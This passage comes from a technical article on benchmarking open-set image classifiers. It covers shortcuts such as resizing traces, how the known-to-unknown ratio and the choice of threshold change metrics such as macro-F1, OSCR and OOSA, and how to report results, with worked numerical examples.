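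These networks were trained with collection labels, whereas an open-set classifier usually trains only on known images, so its training doesn't encourage it to detect traces of resizing in the same way. Another experiment in the study is closer to that situation. It compares DataComp photographs with copies enlarged by a super-resolution network, using features from DINOv2, a large network trained without labels. A simple classifier trained on these features distinguished originals from copies with 76.6% accuracy, but clustering the images without labels did no better than chance. The features contain the trace, but it is too weak to dominate the distances between images. An open-set detector that uses such features might or might not respond to the trace, and only testing that detector can show which.

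A benchmark with images 224 pixels wide needs the same checks as one with images 32 pixels wide. If the known photographs are originally 500 pixels wide and the unknown ones 1,000, resizing shrinks the known ones by a factor of 2.2 and the unknown ones by a factor of 4.5. The builder should publish the range of source sizes and compare known and unknown images of similar original size.

### Matching the processing on both sides

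Researchers who detect generated images have gone further and made the real and generated images match. In *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024) examined a leading detector trained on generated images that were all 256 pixels square and real images, many of which were larger. Training resized random crops to 256 pixels, which always enlarged the crops from generated images but shrank some of those from real ones.

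The detector had learned to use resizing as a cue. When Sundara Rajan and colleagues shrank generated images, it soon began to classify them as real, and when they enlarged real photographs, it became more likely to classify them as generated.

To solve this, they passed each real photograph through the generator's autoencoder, which compresses an image and rebuilds it. The copy has the same size, shape and content as the original but carries the generator's traces. They trained a detector on these pairs and tested it on images from another generator, Playground, after random compression, blurring, colour changes and resizing. It recognised 61% of them, or 76% when each photograph and its copy were in the same training batch. The older detector recognised 24%.

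Someone building an open-set benchmark can't make a copy of a photograph that differs only in class, but they can take known and unknown classes from one source, with similar image sizes and file formats, and process them with the same program. Even careful matching can miss a difference between the groups. For example, a detector of generated images was trained on real photographs and rebuilt copies of them. Some of the photographs had been saved as .webp files, and the copies lacked the marks of that compression. The detector learned to associate those marks with real images, so it was more easily fooled by generated images in that format.

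### Signs of shortcuts in ImageNet-scale tests

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that some progress on ImageNet-scale benchmarks comes from differences between image sources. The table gives the AUROC when the known images are ordinary ImageNet photographs. ImageNet-OOD comes from the same collection as the known images, while OpenImage-O comes from a different one. ASH-B simplifies a network's features before computing a score.

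| Method | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Largest logit | 0.879 | 0.805 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 |

On OpenImage-O, the three newer scores beat softmax by 3.3 to 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, the largest gain is 0.7 points. This drop is expected if the newer scores respond to traces of the source, but the two sets also contain different classes; for example, ImageNet-OOD leaves out all living things. The comparison can't show how much of the drop came from JPEG quality, resolution or subject matter.

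Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, used only images from ImageNet's own validation set. They searched it for mislabelled photographs that belong to none of the 1,000 classes and kept 655 of 2,597 candidates, covering 522 new classes. For EVA02-L, a strong recent network, the lowest FPR95 among 21 detection methods was 65.0% on these images, compared with 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD.

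Shortcuts in the other sets do not explain the whole difference. These photographs ended up in ImageNet because people had mistaken them for known classes, and more than half show a close relative of the class on the label, such as a different breed, so they would be hard to reject whatever their source. To isolate the effect of the source, a researcher could collect photographs of the same 522 classes elsewhere and have people confirm that they are just as easy to confuse with the known classes.

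The way a builder selects images can also distort a comparison between networks. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) criticises ImageNet-O because its builders chose images that ResNet-50 had trouble rejecting, which makes ResNet-50 score unusually badly on it.

### When detecting changed images is useful

A classifier in use will also receive blurred, strangely cropped and heavily compressed photographs. A detector that detects these changes is useful when they make the classifier fail. But if the classifier still labels a compressed photograph of a dog correctly, rejecting it is a mistake.

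Yang and colleagues measured both new-class detection and failure detection. In failure detection, a method should accept images that the network labels correctly and reject all others, including images of new classes. With sketches as the known images, the softmax score's AUROC was 0.464 for detecting new classes but 0.768 for detecting failures, because the network mislabeled many of the sketches. With ordinary photographs, the largest logit was slightly better than softmax at detecting new classes (0.805 vs. 0.798) but worse at detecting failures (0.841 vs. 0.869).

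A detector that relies on differences in compression or resizing also fails when new classes come through the same camera as the known ones. A plankton scanner, for example, photographs familiar and unfamiliar organisms in the same way.

A test on altered images can still be useful if it is labeled as a separate test. Anirudh and Thiagarajan used heavily blurred ImageNet photographs as outliers, and their method AMP reached an AUROC of 0.991, against 0.934 for a plain ResNet-50. The blurred photographs contained no new classes, so a detector that responded only to class would have scored 0.5. Bitterwolf and colleagues kept their synthetic images separate from NINCO and called them "unit-tests".

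A benchmark can report separately how well a detector rejects new classes and how it handles altered images of known classes. To test new classes, the builder should take known and unknown images from the same source, process them the same way, and report the usual AUROC and FPR95. To test altered images, the builder changes images of known classes by a stated amount and reports the classifier's accuracy on them, along with separate rejection rates for the images it labels correctly and incorrectly. In the invented example, detector A would have a rejection rate of 40% for new classes and 35% for altered known images, and B would have 55% and 10%. B is better on both measures if the classifier labels most of the altered images correctly, but A's 35% is an advantage if the classifier mislabels most of them.

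## Setting the known-to-unknown ratio, the threshold and the metric

After choosing and checking the images, the builder must decide how many unknown ones to include, where to set the threshold and which metric to report. These decisions can change a published score even if the detector treats every kind of image as before.

### The 1:1 convention

Yoshihashi and colleagues gave each outlier set 10,000 images to match the 10,000 test images in each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, which they describe as a known-to-unknown ratio of 1:1. This was easy for CIFAR-10 because the LSUN and TinyImageNet test sets also have 10,000 images. Newer work continues the practice. For example, *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) computes its open-set scores on a balanced set.

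Using equal numbers of known and unknown test images is a sensible way to measure the error rates on both groups with similar precision. But equal numbers don't show how often unknown images occur in use. A classifier that sorts ten products on a conveyor belt may get one image of a foreign object in a thousand, while one used with a forest camera may mostly get images of animals it wasn't trained on.

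The known-to-unknown ratio is based on the number of images, and openness on the number of classes. Adding all 10,000 LSUN test images to CIFAR-10 introduces ten unknown classes, while adding the 10,000 from TinyImageNet introduces 200. Both tests have a 1:1 ratio, but their openness is 18% and 70% if the target classes are the known ones. Keeping only 100 images of each LSUN class would change the ratio to 10:1 and leave the openness at 18%. In class separation, the ratio and openness usually change together. For example, the TinyImageNet test with 20 known and 180 unknown classes has nine unknown images for every known one.

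### One detector, three mixes

Suppose a test has ten known classes with 1,000 images each. In every class, the detector accepts and correctly labels 900 images, accepts but mislabels 50, and rejects 50. It also accepts 35% of the unknown images. The wrong labels and the accepted unknown images are spread evenly over the ten classes.

Let $r$ be the number of unknown images per known image, $a$ the share of known images that the detector accepts, $c$ the share that it accepts and labels correctly, and $f$ the share of unknown images that it accepts. With $K$ known classes of equal size, the F1-scores are

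$$
F_{\text{known}} = \frac{2c}{1 + a + fr}, \qquad F_{\text{unknown}} = \frac{2(1-f)\,r}{(2-f)\,r + 1 - a}
$$

$$
\text{macro-F1} = \frac{K F_{\text{known}} + F_{\text{unknown}}}{K+1}
$$

Here $c$ is 0.90, $a$ is 0.95 and $f$ is 0.35. At a 1:1 ratio, each known class has an F1-score of 1.8/2.3, or 0.783, and "unknown" has an F1-score of 1.3/1.7, or 0.765. The table shows what happens when only the number of unknown images changes.

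| | Ten knowns per unknown | 1:1 | Ten unknowns per known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown images | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| F1 of each known class | 0.907 | 0.783 | 0.330 |
| F1 of "unknown" | 0.605 | 0.765 | 0.785 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| FPR95 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Correct labels among accepted images | 91% | 69% | 20% |

Adding more unknown images from the same source doesn't change AUROC, but it lowers macro-F1 because every accepted unknown image is a false positive for some known class. With ten unknown images for every known image, the classifier assigns each class label correctly to 900 images and incorrectly to 3,550.

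This fall reflects real errors, since someone who uses the detector where unknown images are that common will find four out of five labels wrong. The macro-F1 from a 1:1 test doesn't show this.

Yoshihashi and colleagues also tested their methods on Wikipedia articles, with four known classes and four, eight or ten unknown ones. The softmax rule's F1 fell from 0.662 with four unknown classes to 0.503 with eight and 0.460 with ten. If every class has the same number of test articles, $r$, the ratio of unknown to known articles, rises from 1 to 2 and then 2.5. Suppose a detector accepts 74% of the unknown articles in all three tests, and accepts all the known articles and labels 99% of them correctly. Its F1 would fall from 0.66 to 0.54 and then 0.49. Most of the fall in the softmax rule's F1 could therefore come from the larger number of unknown articles, even if the added classes are no harder.

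Other scores also have the mix built into them:

- **Detection error:** Liang and colleagues average the error rates on known and unknown images at the threshold that accepts 95% of the known ones. On TinyImageNet crops, this gives 19.9% for the softmax score and 4.7% for ODIN. With ten knowns per unknown, the same detectors would make errors on 7.7% and 4.9% of the images.
- **AUPR,** the area under the precision-recall curve: random scoring gets roughly the share of images that count as positive, so 0.5 is chance level only in a balanced test. In *Open Horizons*, one detector has an AUROC of 0.509, close to chance, and an AUPR of 0.405, which suggests that about 40% of the test images counted as positive.
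- **Counts of errors:** object-detection papers often report how many unknown objects a detector labelled as known. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) divides this count by the number of unknown objects, because the raw counts aren't comparable across datasets.

### The score for rejecting nothing

As with the MNIST sets, a classifier that never rejects an image still gets a macro-F1 well above zero. With $a$ and $f$ both equal to 1, "unknown" has an F1-score of zero, and if the unknown images are spread evenly over the known classes, the formula becomes

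$$
\text{macro-F1} = \frac{K}{K+1} \times \frac{2c}{2+r}
$$

where $c$ is now the ordinary accuracy on the known classes. For ten classes and an accuracy of 93%, this gives 0.56 at 1:1 and about 0.81 with ten knowns per unknown. A macro-F1 of 0.81 sounds respectable, and in the second case it takes no open-set method at all.

Yoshihashi and colleagues report scores of 0.639 to 0.653 for the softmax rule on CIFAR-10 with the four cropped and resized outlier sets. Their plain network has an accuracy of 93.4%, so it would score 0.57 if it rejected nothing. The softmax rule would need to reject only 20% to 25% of the unknown images to reach the reported scores, if it rejected no known images and spread the accepted unknown ones evenly across the known classes.

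It may have rejected even fewer, because an even spread gives the lowest possible score. If the same network labelled all 10,000 unknown images as one class, its macro-F1 would be 0.78, higher than CROSR's best score on that network, 0.749. A network is unlikely to put varied photographs all in one class, but it could easily put most LSUN scenes in a few classes. A paper that reports macro-F1 should therefore also give the share of unknown images rejected.

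### Choosing the threshold

The fixed threshold of 0.5 that Yoshihashi and colleagues use is simple and needs no test data, but it may reject 1% of the known images with one method and 15% with another, and a logit or a distance has no natural halfway point. They partly address this by plotting F1 against the threshold for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-crop. CROSR has the highest F1 at every threshold, so its best F1 must also be higher than the best of the other methods.

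Park and colleagues instead choose the threshold that rejects 10% of the validation images. This requires no unknown images, and methods that score on different scales then reject about the same share of known images. However, it rejects about a tenth of the known images even when unknown ones are rare.

The two rules can produce very different scores from the same detector. Suppose a threshold of 0.5 rejects 1% of the known images and 20% of the unknown ones, and 92.5% of all known images are accepted with the right label. Suppose the 10% rule rejects 10% of the known images and 75% of the unknown ones, and 88% of all known images are accepted with the right label. At a known-to-unknown ratio of 1:1, macro-F1 is then 0.63 with the first rule and 0.82 with the second. Park and colleagues credit their rule to earlier papers, including one by Yoshihashi and colleagues, but that paper gives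 a threshold of 0.5. Part of the gap between the scores Park and colleagues copied and their own may therefore come from the threshold.

FPR95 needs a threshold too, and researchers normally choose it using the known test images, which a deployed system can't do. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), which concerns radio signals rather than images, reports both the share of unknown signals accepted when 90% of the known test signals pass and the share accepted at a threshold set beforehand on validation signals. The second figure shows what happens if scores shift between validation and use.

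The next table lists the images that each rule needs.

| Rule | Images that set the threshold |
|---|---|
| Fixed value, such as 0.5 | none |
| Reject 10% of validation images | known validation images |
| Accept 95% of known test images (FPR95) | known test images |
| Accept 5% of unknown test images | unknown test images |
| Highest accuracy on a validation mix | known validation images and separate unknown ones |

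A 95% threshold can also be set in different ways. *Open Horizons* sets it where the detector rejects 95% of the unknown images. The error rate at that threshold is the share of known images rejected, so it is not comparable with an FPR95 that measures the share of unknown images accepted.

### Tuning on the test outliers

Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's temperature and pixel shift by trying 210 combinations on 1,000 images held out from each outlier set and keeping the one with the lowest FPR95. They used no image for both tuning and testing, and 1,000 images are enough to keep chance errors small. However, they tuned the method on the same kinds of unknown images they tested it on, and such images are rarely available before a classifier is put into use.

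They reply that the choice of tuning set appears to matter little, and most of their results for a CIFAR-10 DenseNet support this. On resized TinyImageNet images, ODIN's FPR95 is 7.5% with settings chosen on any of six sets, including pure noise. With settings chosen on LSUN crops, however, it doubles to 14.9%, and the FPR95 on iSUN images rises from 6.3% to 12.6%. Both are still far below the softmax score's 40.7% and 37.2%. In these tests, ODIN therefore outperforms the softmax score whichever tuning set is used, but the size of its lead depends on that set.

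A bigger problem is that all seven tuning sets contain either noise or images from another dataset. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-80, the best temperature and shift were 1 and 0.0002 for the 20 held-out classes, but 1,000 and 0.002 for TinyImageNet crops. Tuning ODIN on photographs from another dataset would therefore give settings far from the best ones for new classes whose images resemble the training images.

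As in class separation, tuning on a separate group of unknown classes keeps methods from learning about the test images in advance. With borrowed images, the group should also come from a source that isn't in the test. Every method should use the same group, which shouldn't include classes that served as negatives in training. In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) compared eight methods on the three ImageNet protocols with negative classes, and again most did well on the negatives but tended to do poorly on new classes.

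### The open-set classification rate curve

AUROC avoids the choice of threshold but ignores whether the accepted images get the right label. Dhamija, Günther and Boult proposed a curve in 2018 that includes both. Palechor and colleagues define its two quantities as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

$$
\text{CCR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{known images with the right label and a score above } \theta}{\text{all known images}}
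$$

$$
\text{FPR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{unknown images with a score above } \theta}{\text{all unknown images}}
$$

The open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve plots the correct classification rate (CCR) against the false positive rate (FPR) as the threshold $\theta$ falls. CCR is a share of the known images and FPR is a share of the unknown images, so the curve doesn't depend on the known-to-unknown ratio.

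The small test with an AUROC of 0.94 can show how it works. Eighteen of its 20 known images score above 0.93, and the other two score 0.62 and 0.55. The five unknown images score 0.92, 0.70, 0.64, 0.40 and 0.30. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 17 of the 18 high-scoring known images and the one at 0.62, but mislabels the one at 0.55.

| FPR | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
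| Highest CCR | 85% | 85% | 85% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

At the right-hand end of the curve, the classifier rejects nothing and the CCR equals its ordinary accuracy. The area under the curve is the probability that a random known image gets the right label and scores higher than a random unknown image. Of the 100 pairs of known and unknown images, the 17 correctly labelled images with high scores account for 85 that meet both conditions, and the one at 0.62 accounts for two, so the area is 0.87.

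This area can't exceed either the accuracy or the AUROC. A method can therefore raise the area just by labelling known images better, which is another reason to report accuracy alongside it. The area also averages over thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that accepts 90% of the unknown images.

Many papers report OSCR as a single number without explaining how they computed it. Bisgin and colleagues assume that these papers mean the area under the curve, but say they can't compare results with them. Recent papers are often more specific. *SmoothOperator* reports the CCR at an FPR of 5% and a score for the whole curve. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) reports the CCR at chosen FPRs, the area under the OSCR curve, and AUROC.

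An average CCR can hide large differences between classes. With one threshold for all classes, a detector might accept and correctly label 95% of the cars but only 50% of the birds. *GHOST* (2025) uses OSCR as its main metric and also measures how much the CCR varies across classes at the same threshold.

### Operational open-set accuracy

A point on the OSCR curve tells an engineer how a detector performs at a given FPR, but finding the threshold for that FPR takes unknown images from the test. Cruz and colleagues therefore designed a metric that includes the choice of threshold. They start with a weighted average of the CCR and the unknown rejection rate (URR), which is 1 − FPR:

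$$
\text{OSA}(\theta) = \alpha \, \text{CCR}(\theta) + (1 - \alpha) \, \text{URR}(\theta)
$$

The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. If it equals the share of known images in the test set, open-set accuracy (OSA) is the share of all test images that the detector handles correctly. Operational open-set accuracy (OOSA) is the OSA on the test images at the threshold that gave the highest OSA on known validation images and a surrogate set of unknown images.

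The known-to-unknown ratio affects both the choice of threshold and the final average. The table shows the OSA of an invented detector at three thresholds.

| Threshold | CCR | URR | Ten knowns per unknown | 1:1 | Ten unknowns per known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 92% | 50% | **0.882** | 0.710 | 0.538 |
| Middle | 88% | 80% | 0.873 | **0.840** | 0.807 |
| High | 70% | 92% | 0.720 | 0.810 | **0.900** |

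The best threshold depends on the mix of known and unknown images. Cruz and colleagues argue that engineers usually have a rough idea of how many of each to expect, and $\alpha$ could express that estimate. But in most of their experiments, they set it from the number of images in each dataset. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* likewise takes $\alpha$ from the test-set counts, which reflect what the builder collected and not what a user will encounter.

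OOSA is hard to compare across datasets when $\alpha$, the known share of the test images, differs. Cruz and colleagues test 10,000 known images at a time against either about 5,100 unknown images from Textures or 50,000 from the easy split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, so $\alpha$ is 0.66 for Textures and 0.17 for the easy split. With Hiera-H, PostMax has a higher AUROC on Textures than on the easy split (0.93 against 0.86) but a lower OOSA (0.764 against 0.818).

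The weights can explain this. The threshold and the known images are the same for both datasets, so the CCR must be the same, and a value of about 0.67 fits the published scores. PostMax would then reject about 95% of the Textures images and 85% of the easy split. With equal weights, its OOSA would be 0.81 on Textures and 0.76 on the easy split, which ranks the two datasets in the same order as AUROC does.

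The surrogate set matters too, as it did for PostMax with ResNet-50 on iNaturalist. On Textures with Hiera-H, PostMax beat the softmax score by 0.008 with the hard split as the surrogate, but by 0.046 when Rabinowitz and colleagues used OpenImage-O.

OOSA and the area under the OSCR curve can rank methods differently. In Rabinowitz and colleagues' results for ConvNeXtV2-H on Textures, the largest logit does better than the softmax score on OOSA, 0.773 to 0.756, but slightly worse on the area, 0.779 to 0.782.

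*SmoothOperator* does not use OOSA because the surrogate set often comes from a different dataset. This objection is fair, since the choice of surrogate can change the result a lot. But the CCR at an FPR of 5% doesn't solve the problem, because its threshold depends on the unknown test images. OOSA at least tests whether a threshold chosen on some unknown images works on others. A benchmark that uses OOSA should name the surrogate set, publish $\alpha$ and repeat the test with a second surrogate.

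### Reporting results when the true ratio is unknown

The most useful figures are the CCR and the URR at a threshold chosen without the test images. Neither depends on the ratio, and readers can combine them for whatever mix of known and unknown images they expect. *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* (2026) reports the threshold, the accuracy on known people and the rejection rate for unknown people in this way. For readers to compute macro-F1, a paper would also have to give the share of known images accepted and the labels given to the accepted unknown images.

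Separate rates also show when one method is better than another. Suppose method A has a CCR of 90% and a URR of 65%, while B has 85% and 80%. A gains five points on known images and loses 15 on unknown ones, so the two have the same overall accuracy when

$$
r = \frac{\text{CCR}_A - \text{CCR}_B}{\text{URR}_B - \text{URR}_A} = \frac{0.05}{0.15} = \frac{1}{3}
$$

Method A is better with fewer than one unknown image per three known images, and method B is better with more. If accepting an unknown image does five times as much harm as losing a known one, the break-even point drops to one unknown image per 15 known images. These figures apply when each method's threshold stays fixed. A full comparison would use validation images to choose the best threshold for each method at every ratio, and plot the results from perhaps 100 known images per unknown image to ten unknown images per known image.

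The builder can use one test set for every ratio by measuring the rates on all available images and applying the weights afterwards. This is better than discarding unknown images to imitate a setting where unknowns are rare, because a smaller sample makes the URR less precise. The loss of precision matters most at strict thresholds. The vein study also reports results at FPRs of 1% and 0.1%. With 10,000 unknown images, an FPR of 0.1% means that only ten were accepted, and chance could easily make that six or 14.
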